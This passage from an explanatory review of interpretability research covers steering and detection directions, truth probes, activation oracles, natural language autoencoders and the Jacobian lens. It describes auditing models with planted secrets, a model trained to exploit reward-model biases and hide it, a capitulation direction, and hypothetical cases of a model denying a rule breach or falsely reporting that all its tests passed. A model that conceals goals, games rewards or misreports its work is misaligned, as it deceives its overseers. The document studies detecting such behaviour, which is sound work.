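Sadeghi and Becker compared detection with steering across the whole range of their regularised discriminant, from the covariance-corrected direction at small λ to the difference of means at large λ. To steer, they added a multiple of the direction w to the activation from the last prompt token onwards. For truthfulness, they measured how much this raised the log-probability of the correct answer relative to the best wrong one. For sentiment, they measured how much it favoured positive words over negative ones after "Overall, the experience was".

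A harder push usually has more effect, so the two researchers compared directions at an equal side effect. They measured this on neutral Wikipedia sentences as the average of

Σ p₀ log(p₀ / p₁),

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities for each possible next token without and with the push. The table gives λ as a multiple of the average within-class variance per dimension. Each range covers the tested values within one standard error of the best. The last column shows how well the direction at λ = 1, close to the best detector, steered compared with the difference of means.

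| Concept | Model | Best λ for detection | Best λ for steering | Relative steering effect at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 1–3 | 316 | 0.21 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 100–316 | 0.25 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.3–1 | 32 | 0.64 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 32 | 0.76 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 3 | 32 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 1 | 10–32 | 1.00 |

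Steering worked best closer to the difference of means in all six cases, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept in a wider search. The exact best direction for steering is less certain. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference of means, but the probe's texts were long extracts from reviews, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words of those extracts and the closing phrase. When both tasks used the same texts, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen, but the gap between the best detector and the best steering direction remained.

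### Why covariance separates them

In the worked example, the discriminant at λ = 1 is (2, −1), which detects places better than the difference of means because it subtracts the second number. But adding it to an activation lowers the second number, which mentioning a place doesn't do.

Multiplying the detector by the covariance recovers the difference that the concept makes. Suppose that random noise adds a variance of 1 to each number. The within-class covariance then has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and its product with (2, −1) is

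(2 × 2 − 1 × 1, 1 × 2 − 2 × 1) = (3, 0),

which points along the difference of means. The same holds for any exact discriminant: if S is the within-class covariance, w = S⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) implies Sw = μ₁ − μ₀. A good detector is a filter that cancels noise, while the difference of means is the pattern that the concept leaves in the activations. Haufe and others made this distinction for brain imaging in 2014.

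If a model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference of means, the relative steering effect should be

(relative strength of the push) × (cosine between w and the difference of means).

At the detection end of the family, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push just 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. The formula gives roughly the right λ for the steering peak in all six cases. For truthfulness at λ = 1, it gives 0.38 in Llama and 0.33 in Qwen, while the measured values were 0.21 and 0.25. In Gemma it gives 0.33 for truthfulness and 0.57 for sentiment, far below the measured 0.64 and 1.00. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this gap to a large component of Gemma's difference of means that neither detects nor steers.

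Their explanation covers the geometry but not why later layers should respond to the difference of means. The formula doesn't fully account for sentiment either, because parts of the push at right angles to that difference also had an effect in Llama and Qwen.

### Moving directions between models

The two tasks also transferred differently between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the activations of each pair of models, using neutral text. If M carries activations from model A to model B, a push d in A becomes Md in B. A probe needs the map in the opposite direction. With N carrying activations from B to A,

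w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B) = (Nᵀw) · h_B,

so the transferred probe is Nᵀw.

Across twelve combinations of concept and model pair, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Transferred differences of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect, a smaller share than the probes kept in eleven of the twelve cases. Part of this gap arises because AUROC compresses differences near its maximum of 1. On a scale without that ceiling, the probes kept 65% to 79%, and kept more than the differences of means in nine cases. The twelve cases come from only three models. The maps used for the transfer also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

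A separate experiment used the difference between models' mean activations on questions they could and couldn't answer. Pushing activations along this direction towards "unknown" raised the abstention rate by 18 to 44 percentage points on questions the models had answered wrongly and inconsistently. A random push with the same side effect raised it by only 1 to 9 points. On questions where the models had consistently repeated a wrong answer, the push towards "unknown" raised abstention by only 2 to 5 points. It rarely corrected wrong answers, so its main effect was to make models abstain on questions they had answered inconsistently.

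### Taking a truth probe apart

Tiwari and colleagues asked which parts of a probe's direction affect behaviour. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. A truth probe designed by Bürger and others still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The team then split its score into contributions from the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder:

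w · h ≈ Σ fᵢ (w · dᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the activity of feature i and dᵢ is its direction.

One ranking ordered the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe. Another used the gradient of the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False", which estimates how much a small change in the feature would affect the answer. The top 200 features in each ranking shared only 22 members, though that is more than the roughly 2 expected by chance. The team ablated several sets of 16 features and, in a separate test, the whole probe direction.

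| Part removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole probe direction | 18.1% | – |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The contrast between the second and fourth rows matters most. Alignment does not account for how active a feature is. A feature with w · d = 5 and an activity of 0.1 contributes 0.5 to the score, while one with w · d = 1 and an activity of 4 contributes 4. When the team took activity into account, 16 features changed nearly as many answers as the whole direction did. So in this case the probe's score depends largely on something the model uses. It would be a mistake to judge the features by the probe's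 weights alone.

The weights are also an unreliable guide because they depend on the penalty on large weights used in training. The team also fitted logistic regression probes, whose training accuracy stayed at 98% or more whatever the penalty. Yet almost none of the 30 most important features under the strongest penalty were among the top 30 under no penalty. A list of a probe's top features may therefore reflect the penalty more than the model.

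The experiment provides weaker evidence about deception. In a run with 800 statements, Gemma answered "True" 710 times before the ablation. Ablating the features near the top of both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. The share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the model didn't become honest. The features may simply support the answer "True". Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't identified a general mechanism for deception, and most of their evidence comes from one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder.

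### Three directions for giving way

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts when a model will give up a correct answer because the user objects. They tested eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 568 trivia questions. After each answer, the user objected by expressing doubt, citing an authority, showing distress or appealing to other people's opinions, with five wordings of each.

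The researchers computed the direction from questions on which a model switched to a wrong answer after some objections but not after others. They took the average activation before responses in which the model switched and subtracted the average before responses in which it kept its answer. Comparing responses to the same question prevents the direction from just separating hard questions from easy ones. They scored each question with a direction fitted on the others and decided in advance that an AUROC below 0.70 was too weak to use. Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters reached 0.70.

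The researchers ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models and tested them on new questions:

| Model | AUROC | Switched to a wrong answer before ablation | Change, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

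Ablation had a clear effect only in Qwen2.5-7B, where about three quarters of the capitulations remained. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B had beaten a control with shuffled labels, so a researcher who tested only for statistical significance would have reported it as a discovery. Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction affects behaviour.

Three models are too few to establish such a rule, and the comparison is weaker than it looks in the table. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, the effect measured in the larger Qwen model, so ablation could have had the same effect in both. The interval for Llama excludes that effect, but 13% of Llama's responses got stuck in repetition loops in the software used for ablation. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, passed with an AUROC of 0.720, but the researchers postponed its ablation because of their spending limit.

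The AUROC may also exaggerate how well the direction tracks capitulation. Responses to the same question followed different types of objection, and some types made models give way more often, so a direction that detected only the type of objection would score above chance. Small technical choices also matter for an effect of this size. Running the model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed about one label in ten, so the researchers used 32-bit numbers throughout.

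### Tracing a probe's score backwards

Ablating a direction doesn't reveal how the model produced it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace the probe's score back through the model using transcoders. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but its features reproduce what a multilayer perceptron adds to the residual stream:

MLP(h) ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ + b

With transcoders in place of the perceptrons, researchers can draw an attribution graph, which traces how each feature contributes to later features and finally to a chosen number. In earlier graphs that number was usually the score of the next token, but Palit and colleagues chose the score of a probe, w · h. If a model reads a toxic message quoted in a harassment report and continues with the harmless word "removed", a graph for that word doesn't directly explain how the model recognised the toxicity.

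The team built both kinds of graph for each prompt and removed the features that appeared in only one of them, or in both. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
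| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Most of the toxicity probe's score could be removed without changing the model's next token. The truthfulness probe's score was harder to separate from the choice of token because it depended mainly on features that also helped choose the token. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph left the probe's score almost unchanged.

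The clean result for toxicity is partly due to how the team selected the features. A feature missing from the next token's graph seemed to contribute little to that token, so removing it should rarely change the token. The test also covers only one token, and the model might still use its detection of toxicity a sentence later, for example to decide whether to condemn the message.

The graphs may help explain why a probe works better at one layer than another. Summary measures of their structure predicted probe accuracy across layers and concepts with an R² of 0.84. At the layers where probes were most accurate, a few strong features tended to have most of the influence.

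### What a neuron adds

Another way to work from the model's own computation is to study its neurons. Each neuron in a multilayer perceptron adds aᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where aᵢ depends on the current text and dᵢ is a vector learned in training that stays the same for every text. The neuron's activation aᵢ therefore acts as a detector, and dᵢ acts as a steering vector. Many researchers had turned away from neurons because a single neuron often responds to unrelated texts, but they had mainly considered what activates a neuron rather than what it adds.

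*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B that responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", but an automatic description of when it is active didn't mention the name. Its activation is negative in these cases, so it adds its fixed vector to the residual stream with the sign reversed.

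Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Other teams have reached similar conclusions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 neurons control whether a verb agrees with its subject. They also found neurons that link a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by steering them. Unlike a probe's R², this result is evidence that the model uses a piece of geographical knowledge. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company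 Goodfire report that most neurons in a Qwen model have a single main function. Removing the weakest 92% of the neuron activations they studied raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

The remaining activity can still involve many neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the research group inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on the loss to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell as models grew, but the number rose, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. A full account of one prediction may therefore be very long, even if individual neurons are easy to describe.

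An advantage of using neurons for detection is that they need no labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons from descriptions of what activates them and what they add. These neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labels.

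## Can a hidden concept be read without a labelled dataset?

A labelled probe can find only the concepts that researchers chose to label. Choosing neurons by their descriptions removes the need for labels, but the researcher must still have a concept in mind. Someone checking a new model for hidden aims may not know which concept to look for. Several recent methods therefore turn activations into words, in the hope of revealing unexpected concepts.

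### Models with a planted secret

To test such a method, researchers need a model whose hidden concept they already know. Cywiński and others introduced a common test in 2025, in which the model plays a guessing game like Taboo. Fine-tuning teaches it to give hints about a word such as "smile", "leaf" or "gold" without saying it. The training conversations don't contain the word either, so the model has to infer it from the hints.

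Another test uses a Qwen model with a hidden preference for cats, which it acquired from training on lists of numbers with no mention of cats.

These secrets stand in for hidden aims because training put them into the model, they affect its answers, and ordinary questions may not reveal them. They are much simpler than most aims would be. A secret word is always the same, and anyone can check whether a method has found it.

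### Traces of narrow training

In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that planted secrets can be surprisingly easy to find. They compared each fine-tuned model with the original on text that had nothing to do with the secret:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle-layer activations of the first five tokens.
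2. At each of the five positions, subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average over the samples. The result is a vector δ.
3. Turn δ into words. One way is the logit lens, which treats δ as if it came from the last layer and scores every token in the vocabulary. Another is Patchscope, which inserts δ into a prompt that repeats words and records which word the model predicts next.
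4. Add a multiple of δ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests.

This is a difference of means between two models rather than two classes of text, so nobody has to label the texts. When the team steered the cat-loving model this way and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it produced "a cozy cat coffee". At the best position, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of model.

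The team then gave these results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned from harmful advice, six had a secret word, and one had learned to express a love of cats. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the general subject and higher grades required details.

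| What the agent received | Questions it could ask the models | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results from activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Results from activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent without activations did well on the secret-word models because their replies openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game. Its disadvantage was therefore mainly on the other models, most of which had learned false facts.

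Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the same part of the original model's. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested, and better on ordinary text in two.

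Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces. Even one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples made a large difference. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. Broad fine-tuning for chat left little or no trace.

Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic test cases, and they recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training. If a method works on a model trained without that added data, this is therefore weak evidence that it would find an aim acquired in ordinary training.

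### Asking questions about activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, called the target. It starts as a copy of the target. A question might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", where each of the first three question marks holds the place of one activation. After its second layer, the oracle adds the target's activation v to its own activation h at that place, rescaled to the same length:

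h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

*Activation Oracles* describes training an oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions given to the target, and others are yes-or-no questions built from seven labelled datasets. In the rest, which can be made from any text, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from. The method therefore uses labels, but none for the hidden concept. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model took ten hours on one high-end processor.

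The main secret-word test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each with its own secret word. Their fine-tuning data were 90% ordinary chat, to avoid the strong traces that narrow training leaves. The oracle was trained only on activations from the original Gemma, and it named the right word 21% of the time. The best earlier interpretability method was right 4% of the time. In another test, a Llama model secretly followed coded instructions in its prompt. The oracle identified the instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

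Methods that don't need activations were still competitive. The strongest had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret is". It beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

A score of 21% also means that about four in five answers were wrong. The oracle usually gives an answer even when it has little evidence, because it was never trained to express uncertainty. Someone who didn't already know the secret would struggle to pick out the right answers.

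### Oracles that miss their own word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, July 2026) tests whether it helps to train the oracle on activations from the model under investigation. It uses versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. The table gives results for models that would give hints and were trained only on the guessing game, without ordinary chat.

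| Oracle's training activations came from | Named the exact word | Named the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The 94% is far above the 21% in the earlier test, probably in part because these models had no ordinary chat in their fine-tuning data. The activations also came from the models' replies, which often contained hints, so an oracle could sometimes have inferred the word from those. But hints can't explain all of the success, because the oracle trained on the original model still recovered many of the words when the researchers forced the models to give neutral replies such as "I understand".

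The blind spot was specific to the word hidden by the model the oracle was trained on. When a model hid both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. An oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. A likely reason is that each oracle learned to ignore that word, since nearly every activation in its training carried a trace of it and the correct answers never depended on it. All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse any request for the secret, and the differences between them were smaller.

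A linear probe could still identify from a target model's activations which of the five words the model was hiding, or that it was the original model, with over 98% accuracy, even when the model was answering arithmetic questions. However, the training and test examples came from the same fine-tuned models, so the probe could have recognised a model by some other trace of its fine-tuning. Bersia and Gaintseva also report that probes transferred between models that hid the same word but had different training mixtures or rules about refusing. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because those models were trained on overlapping conversations.

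A second set of probes read the oracles' own activations. For replies that gave hints, these probes identified the word about 93% of the time at layer 33, even though the oracles often failed to name it. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that an oracle can represent the word internally without being able to report it. The result is weaker evidence for this than it appears because the probes used activations averaged over the oracle's written answer, which could itself reveal the word. If an oracle always wrote "tree" when the word was "leaf", a probe could identify "leaf" from "tree". According to the paper, the target's activations enter the oracle at layer 18, yet probes at layer 4 were right about 98% of the time. At layer 4, the answer written so far would be the only clue.

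An intervention gives better evidence that the oracle's training is at fault. Undoing training's changes to layers 18 to 23 of the oracle raised the probability of the missing word more than undoing its changes to other layers did.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

An oracle might also give a correct answer that doesn't come from the target's activations. Li and colleagues tested this with Latent Interpretation Tuning, the training method that activation oracles extend. They asked for facts about something in the text, such as a country's currency. With Llama-3.1-8B as both target and describing model, the method was right 64% of the time on average. The same model also scored 64% when given the text and the question but no activations. For a second model, Ministral-8B, the scores were 61% with activations and 68% without.

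Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and had another model answer questions using only the reconstruction. This did about as well as the activation-based method on most kinds of question. A model that describes activations could therefore succeed by recovering the input text and adding its own knowledge.

Tests with profiles of invented people separate what the target model knows from what the describing model knows. When the target had learned profiles shuffled among the names, the describing model's answers matched the original, stereotyped profiles better than the shuffled ones. When only the describing model knew the profiles, its answers still matched them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute.

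Activation oracles did better on a similar set of shuffled profiles. In open models, oracles that had never been trained on the profiles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for the same models without oracle training. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Better guessing might explain part of the gain. But the secret-word results show that at least some answers depend on the activations, because an oracle trained only on the original model has learned nothing about a newly planted secret. Li and colleagues' objection is strongest when the describing model could have guessed the answer from the text.

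### Describing an activation well enough to rebuild it

An oracle can also guess from the question itself. If asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, it can give a plausible answer without reading anything from the activation, so an unprompted mention of Russian is better evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that simple rewordings changed their own oracles' scores by up to ten percentage points.

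Their method, published in May 2026, asks no specific question. It uses two copies of the target model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z of a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, uses only z to produce an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training reduces the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², so a description counts as good if it allows an accurate reconstruction. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with a written description in place of the list of features. Training has four steps:

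1. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads snippets of text and describes what a language model would probably be representing at the end of each. The verbaliser learns to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the descriptions.
2. The verbaliser writes new descriptions of many activations.
3. The reconstructor estimates each activation from its description. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that gave a small error.
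4. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions, and the process repeats from step 2.

The reconstructions accounted for 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance (R² for whole activations) after the first step and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. This score can be high even if the text is false or unreadable. In some runs without the first step, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. When the first step was included, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so the descriptions probably weren't written in a code that only the two copies could read.

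Because the descriptions don't depend on a fixed question, they can help reveal problems that researchers would be unlikely to build a labelled dataset for in advance. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before the prompt contained any plausible clue. Researchers then suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had been left in the original language.

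The descriptions are also somewhat connected to the model's behaviour. Before Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet, a description mentioned "rabbit" as the rhyme. The team edited the description to refer to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version and steered the model with the difference between the two. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

The main practical test was an audit of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. Its training included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. One supposed bias was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. An auditing agent, built on another Claude model, had to find the common cause of the odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports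 that, without access to the training data that had implanted the motive, agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

When the verbaliser named the Oxford study, the name may again have come from its own weights and not from the activation, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model and already contained information about the study. Such a description is still useful in an audit, but it is weaker evidence about what the activation contained. The choice of layer also mattered, since a version trained at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but didn't mention reward models.

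The descriptions often contained false claims about the text. For example, a description might name a particular Korean king when the text mentioned only the dynasty. Further training didn't make these errors less frequent. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more reliable.

Readers can check such claims against the text, but they have no direct way to check claims about what a model suspects. The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of the problems in a standard coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The rate generally fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, as expected if the descriptions track the model's suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the percentages are useful for comparisons but don't measure how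 strongly the model believes it is being tested. The blog post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* doesn't count even implausible descriptions as false, because they might still reflect something in the model's computation.

The method is also expensive. It writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation, whereas a linear probe computes one weighted sum.

### Words the model is disposed to say

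The Jacobian lens (J-lens) produces a ranked list of words without a second language model. Gurnee and others at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It improves on the logit lens, which reads a middle-layer activation as if it came from the last layer.

Suppose the last layer uses the first number of an activation to score "carrot" and the second to score "rabbit", while an earlier layer stores them in the opposite order and the layers in between swap them. For the earlier activation (3, 1), the logit lens gives "carrot" 3 and "rabbit" 1, which is the wrong way round. Swapping the numbers to (1, 3) before applying the logit lens gives the correct scores, 1 for "carrot" and 3 for "rabbit".

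The J-lens estimates this conversion from the model itself. For each layer, it measures how a small change in an activation h would change the last layer's activations at the same token and all later ones. These effects form a table called a Jacobian matrix. Averaging the matrices over many tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix J for the layer, and the lens computes

probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J h)),

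where W holds the model's unembedding vectors, norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one prompt. What remains is a list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later.

The list included "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" for a model trained to write malicious code. These examples are suggestive, but they don't show how often the lens would miss a hidden aim or produce alarming words for a harmless model. The basic lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

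The paper also argues that these word directions form a shared workspace for the model's reasoning. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic asked an outside reader to write, distinguishes the lens as a technique from the structure it is meant to approximate. The lens could be useful even if the claim about a shared workspace is wrong.

In November 2026, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues tested whether the J-lens can show where a labelled probe will work (*Model Internals Speak Volumes*). They had two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, reason through small mazes one step at a time. For the concept of direction, they collected several hundred tokens related to words such as "left" and "up". They defined "loudness" as the logarithm of the total probability that the J-lens gives these tokens. To label the activation at a token, they cut off the model's reasoning there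 and made it choose a move. Guessing among the four moves would be right 25% of the time.

| Where the team tested | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the loudest tokens | 75% | 43% |
| Linear probe at random tokens | 66% | 35% |
| J-lens alone, at the loudest tokens | 27% | 33% |

The probes in the table were trained on random tokens, so their higher accuracy at loud tokens didn't come from training on similar tokens. Accuracy also rose with loudness after the team excluded direction words and their neighbours. Loudness for words about the maze's layout did not predict how well the probes read direction. In GPT-OSS-20B, the accuracy of a probe for whether the goal lay to the left or right, with labels taken from the maze, rose from 60% in the quietest tenth of tokens to 91% in the loudest.

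The lens was less useful for choosing a layer. In GPT-OSS-20B, the layer with the strongest lens signal did slightly worse than the best layer and not clearly better than the middle one. The J-lens alone barely beat guessing at which move that model would choose, so although it could show where the information was, predicting the move still required a probe trained on labelled examples. The researchers also had to know they were looking for direction before they could choose the words. Dimofte and colleagues tried to read the maze's layout as a second concept, but their probes for it did too poorly to test the method.

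## Do probes trained on simple true and false statements detect lies?

Facts about cities or chemical elements are easy to check, so a probe for truth is almost as easy to build as a probe for places. Researchers have long hoped to use such a probe as a lie detector. But a false sentence isn't always a lie, because the speaker may believe it or may not want anyone else to believe it.

| Case | False? | Believed false? | Meant to deceive? |
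|---|---|---|---|
| A model names last year's champion because its training data end there | yes | no | no |
| A user asks for a wrong answer, and the model writes that Paris is in Egypt | yes | yes | no |
| A model playing a medieval physician recommends bleeding for a fever | yes | depends on whose beliefs count | no |
| A model breaks a rule and denies it to avoid the consequences | yes | yes | yes |
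| A model runs one test out of fifty and reports that every test it ran passed | no | no | yes |

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss statements that are misleading but not false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive with such statements.

### What would count as a belief?

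Researchers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes a practical standard for deciding whether they do. Economists can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may have no preference for winning. Researchers can, however, read and change a model's activations, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for a marker of truth there.

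Such a marker should be accurate about facts the model should have learned. It should be coherent, so that "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same score, and a statement and its negation get opposite scores. It should be uniform, so that researchers can read it with the same method whether the subject is cities, numbers or job applicants. The model should also use it, so that if researchers reverse the marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model becomes less likely to recommend an umbrella for a walk in the rain.

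All four properties come in degrees. Accuracy alone is weak evidence because researchers can check it only on settled facts. These facts are also widely believed and easy to verify online, so a probe trained on them may have learned to detect either of those traits instead of truth.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The networks did well even on topics left out of their training. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters and tested them on statements containing "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover three layers.

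| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements, topic left out of training | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, same probes | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Random guessing would be right about half the time. A probe that completely ignored "not" would be right about a negated statement only when it was wrong about the original, which happens less than 20% of the time for the scientific facts. The measured accuracy of 37–41% is between these figures, so the probes probably relied heavily on something that "not" doesn't change.

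Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied this with cleaner data. They used templates to write statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means in English, and which of two numbers is larger. They also wrote negated versions and versions with "smaller than". They ran all the statements through the three sizes of Llama-2 and recorded the activation at the end of each statement, usually at the full stop.

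Some of what the probes learned did transfer. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on number comparisons labelled over 95% of the Spanish translations correctly. But in the 13B model, true and false "larger than" statements separated along one direction and "smaller than" statements along the opposite one, while in the 70B model both kinds shared a direction.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the activations represent both truth and some other feature, such as how closely two things are associated. Suppose one number in the activation is *t* for true statements and −*t* for false ones, and another is *a* for closely associated pairs and −*a* for other pairs.

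| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | t | a |
| Paris is in Japan | −t | −a |
| Paris is not in France | −t | a |
| Paris is not in Japan | t | −a |

The difference of means is (2t, 2a) for the plain statements and (2t, −2a) for the negated ones. The cosine between these two directions is

(t² − a²) / (t² + a²).

The directions are nearly opposite if association is much stronger than truth, perpendicular if the two features are equally strong, and nearly the same if truth is much stronger. In the 13B model, the directions for city statements and their negations were opposite in early layers, then perpendicular, and finally aligned. Training on both kinds of statement gives (2t, 0), which removes association from the probe, and such training did improve transfer in the experiments. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) also explains the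 failure on negations by a two-dimensional space. Its classifier reached 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

Marks and Tegmark also checked whether the probes had only learned to recognise likely text. Likely statements are usually true, unless they contain "not". After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B assigns the highest probability to France of any country. The correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. Probes trained to recognise likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation was negative, so truth probes must use something else as well.

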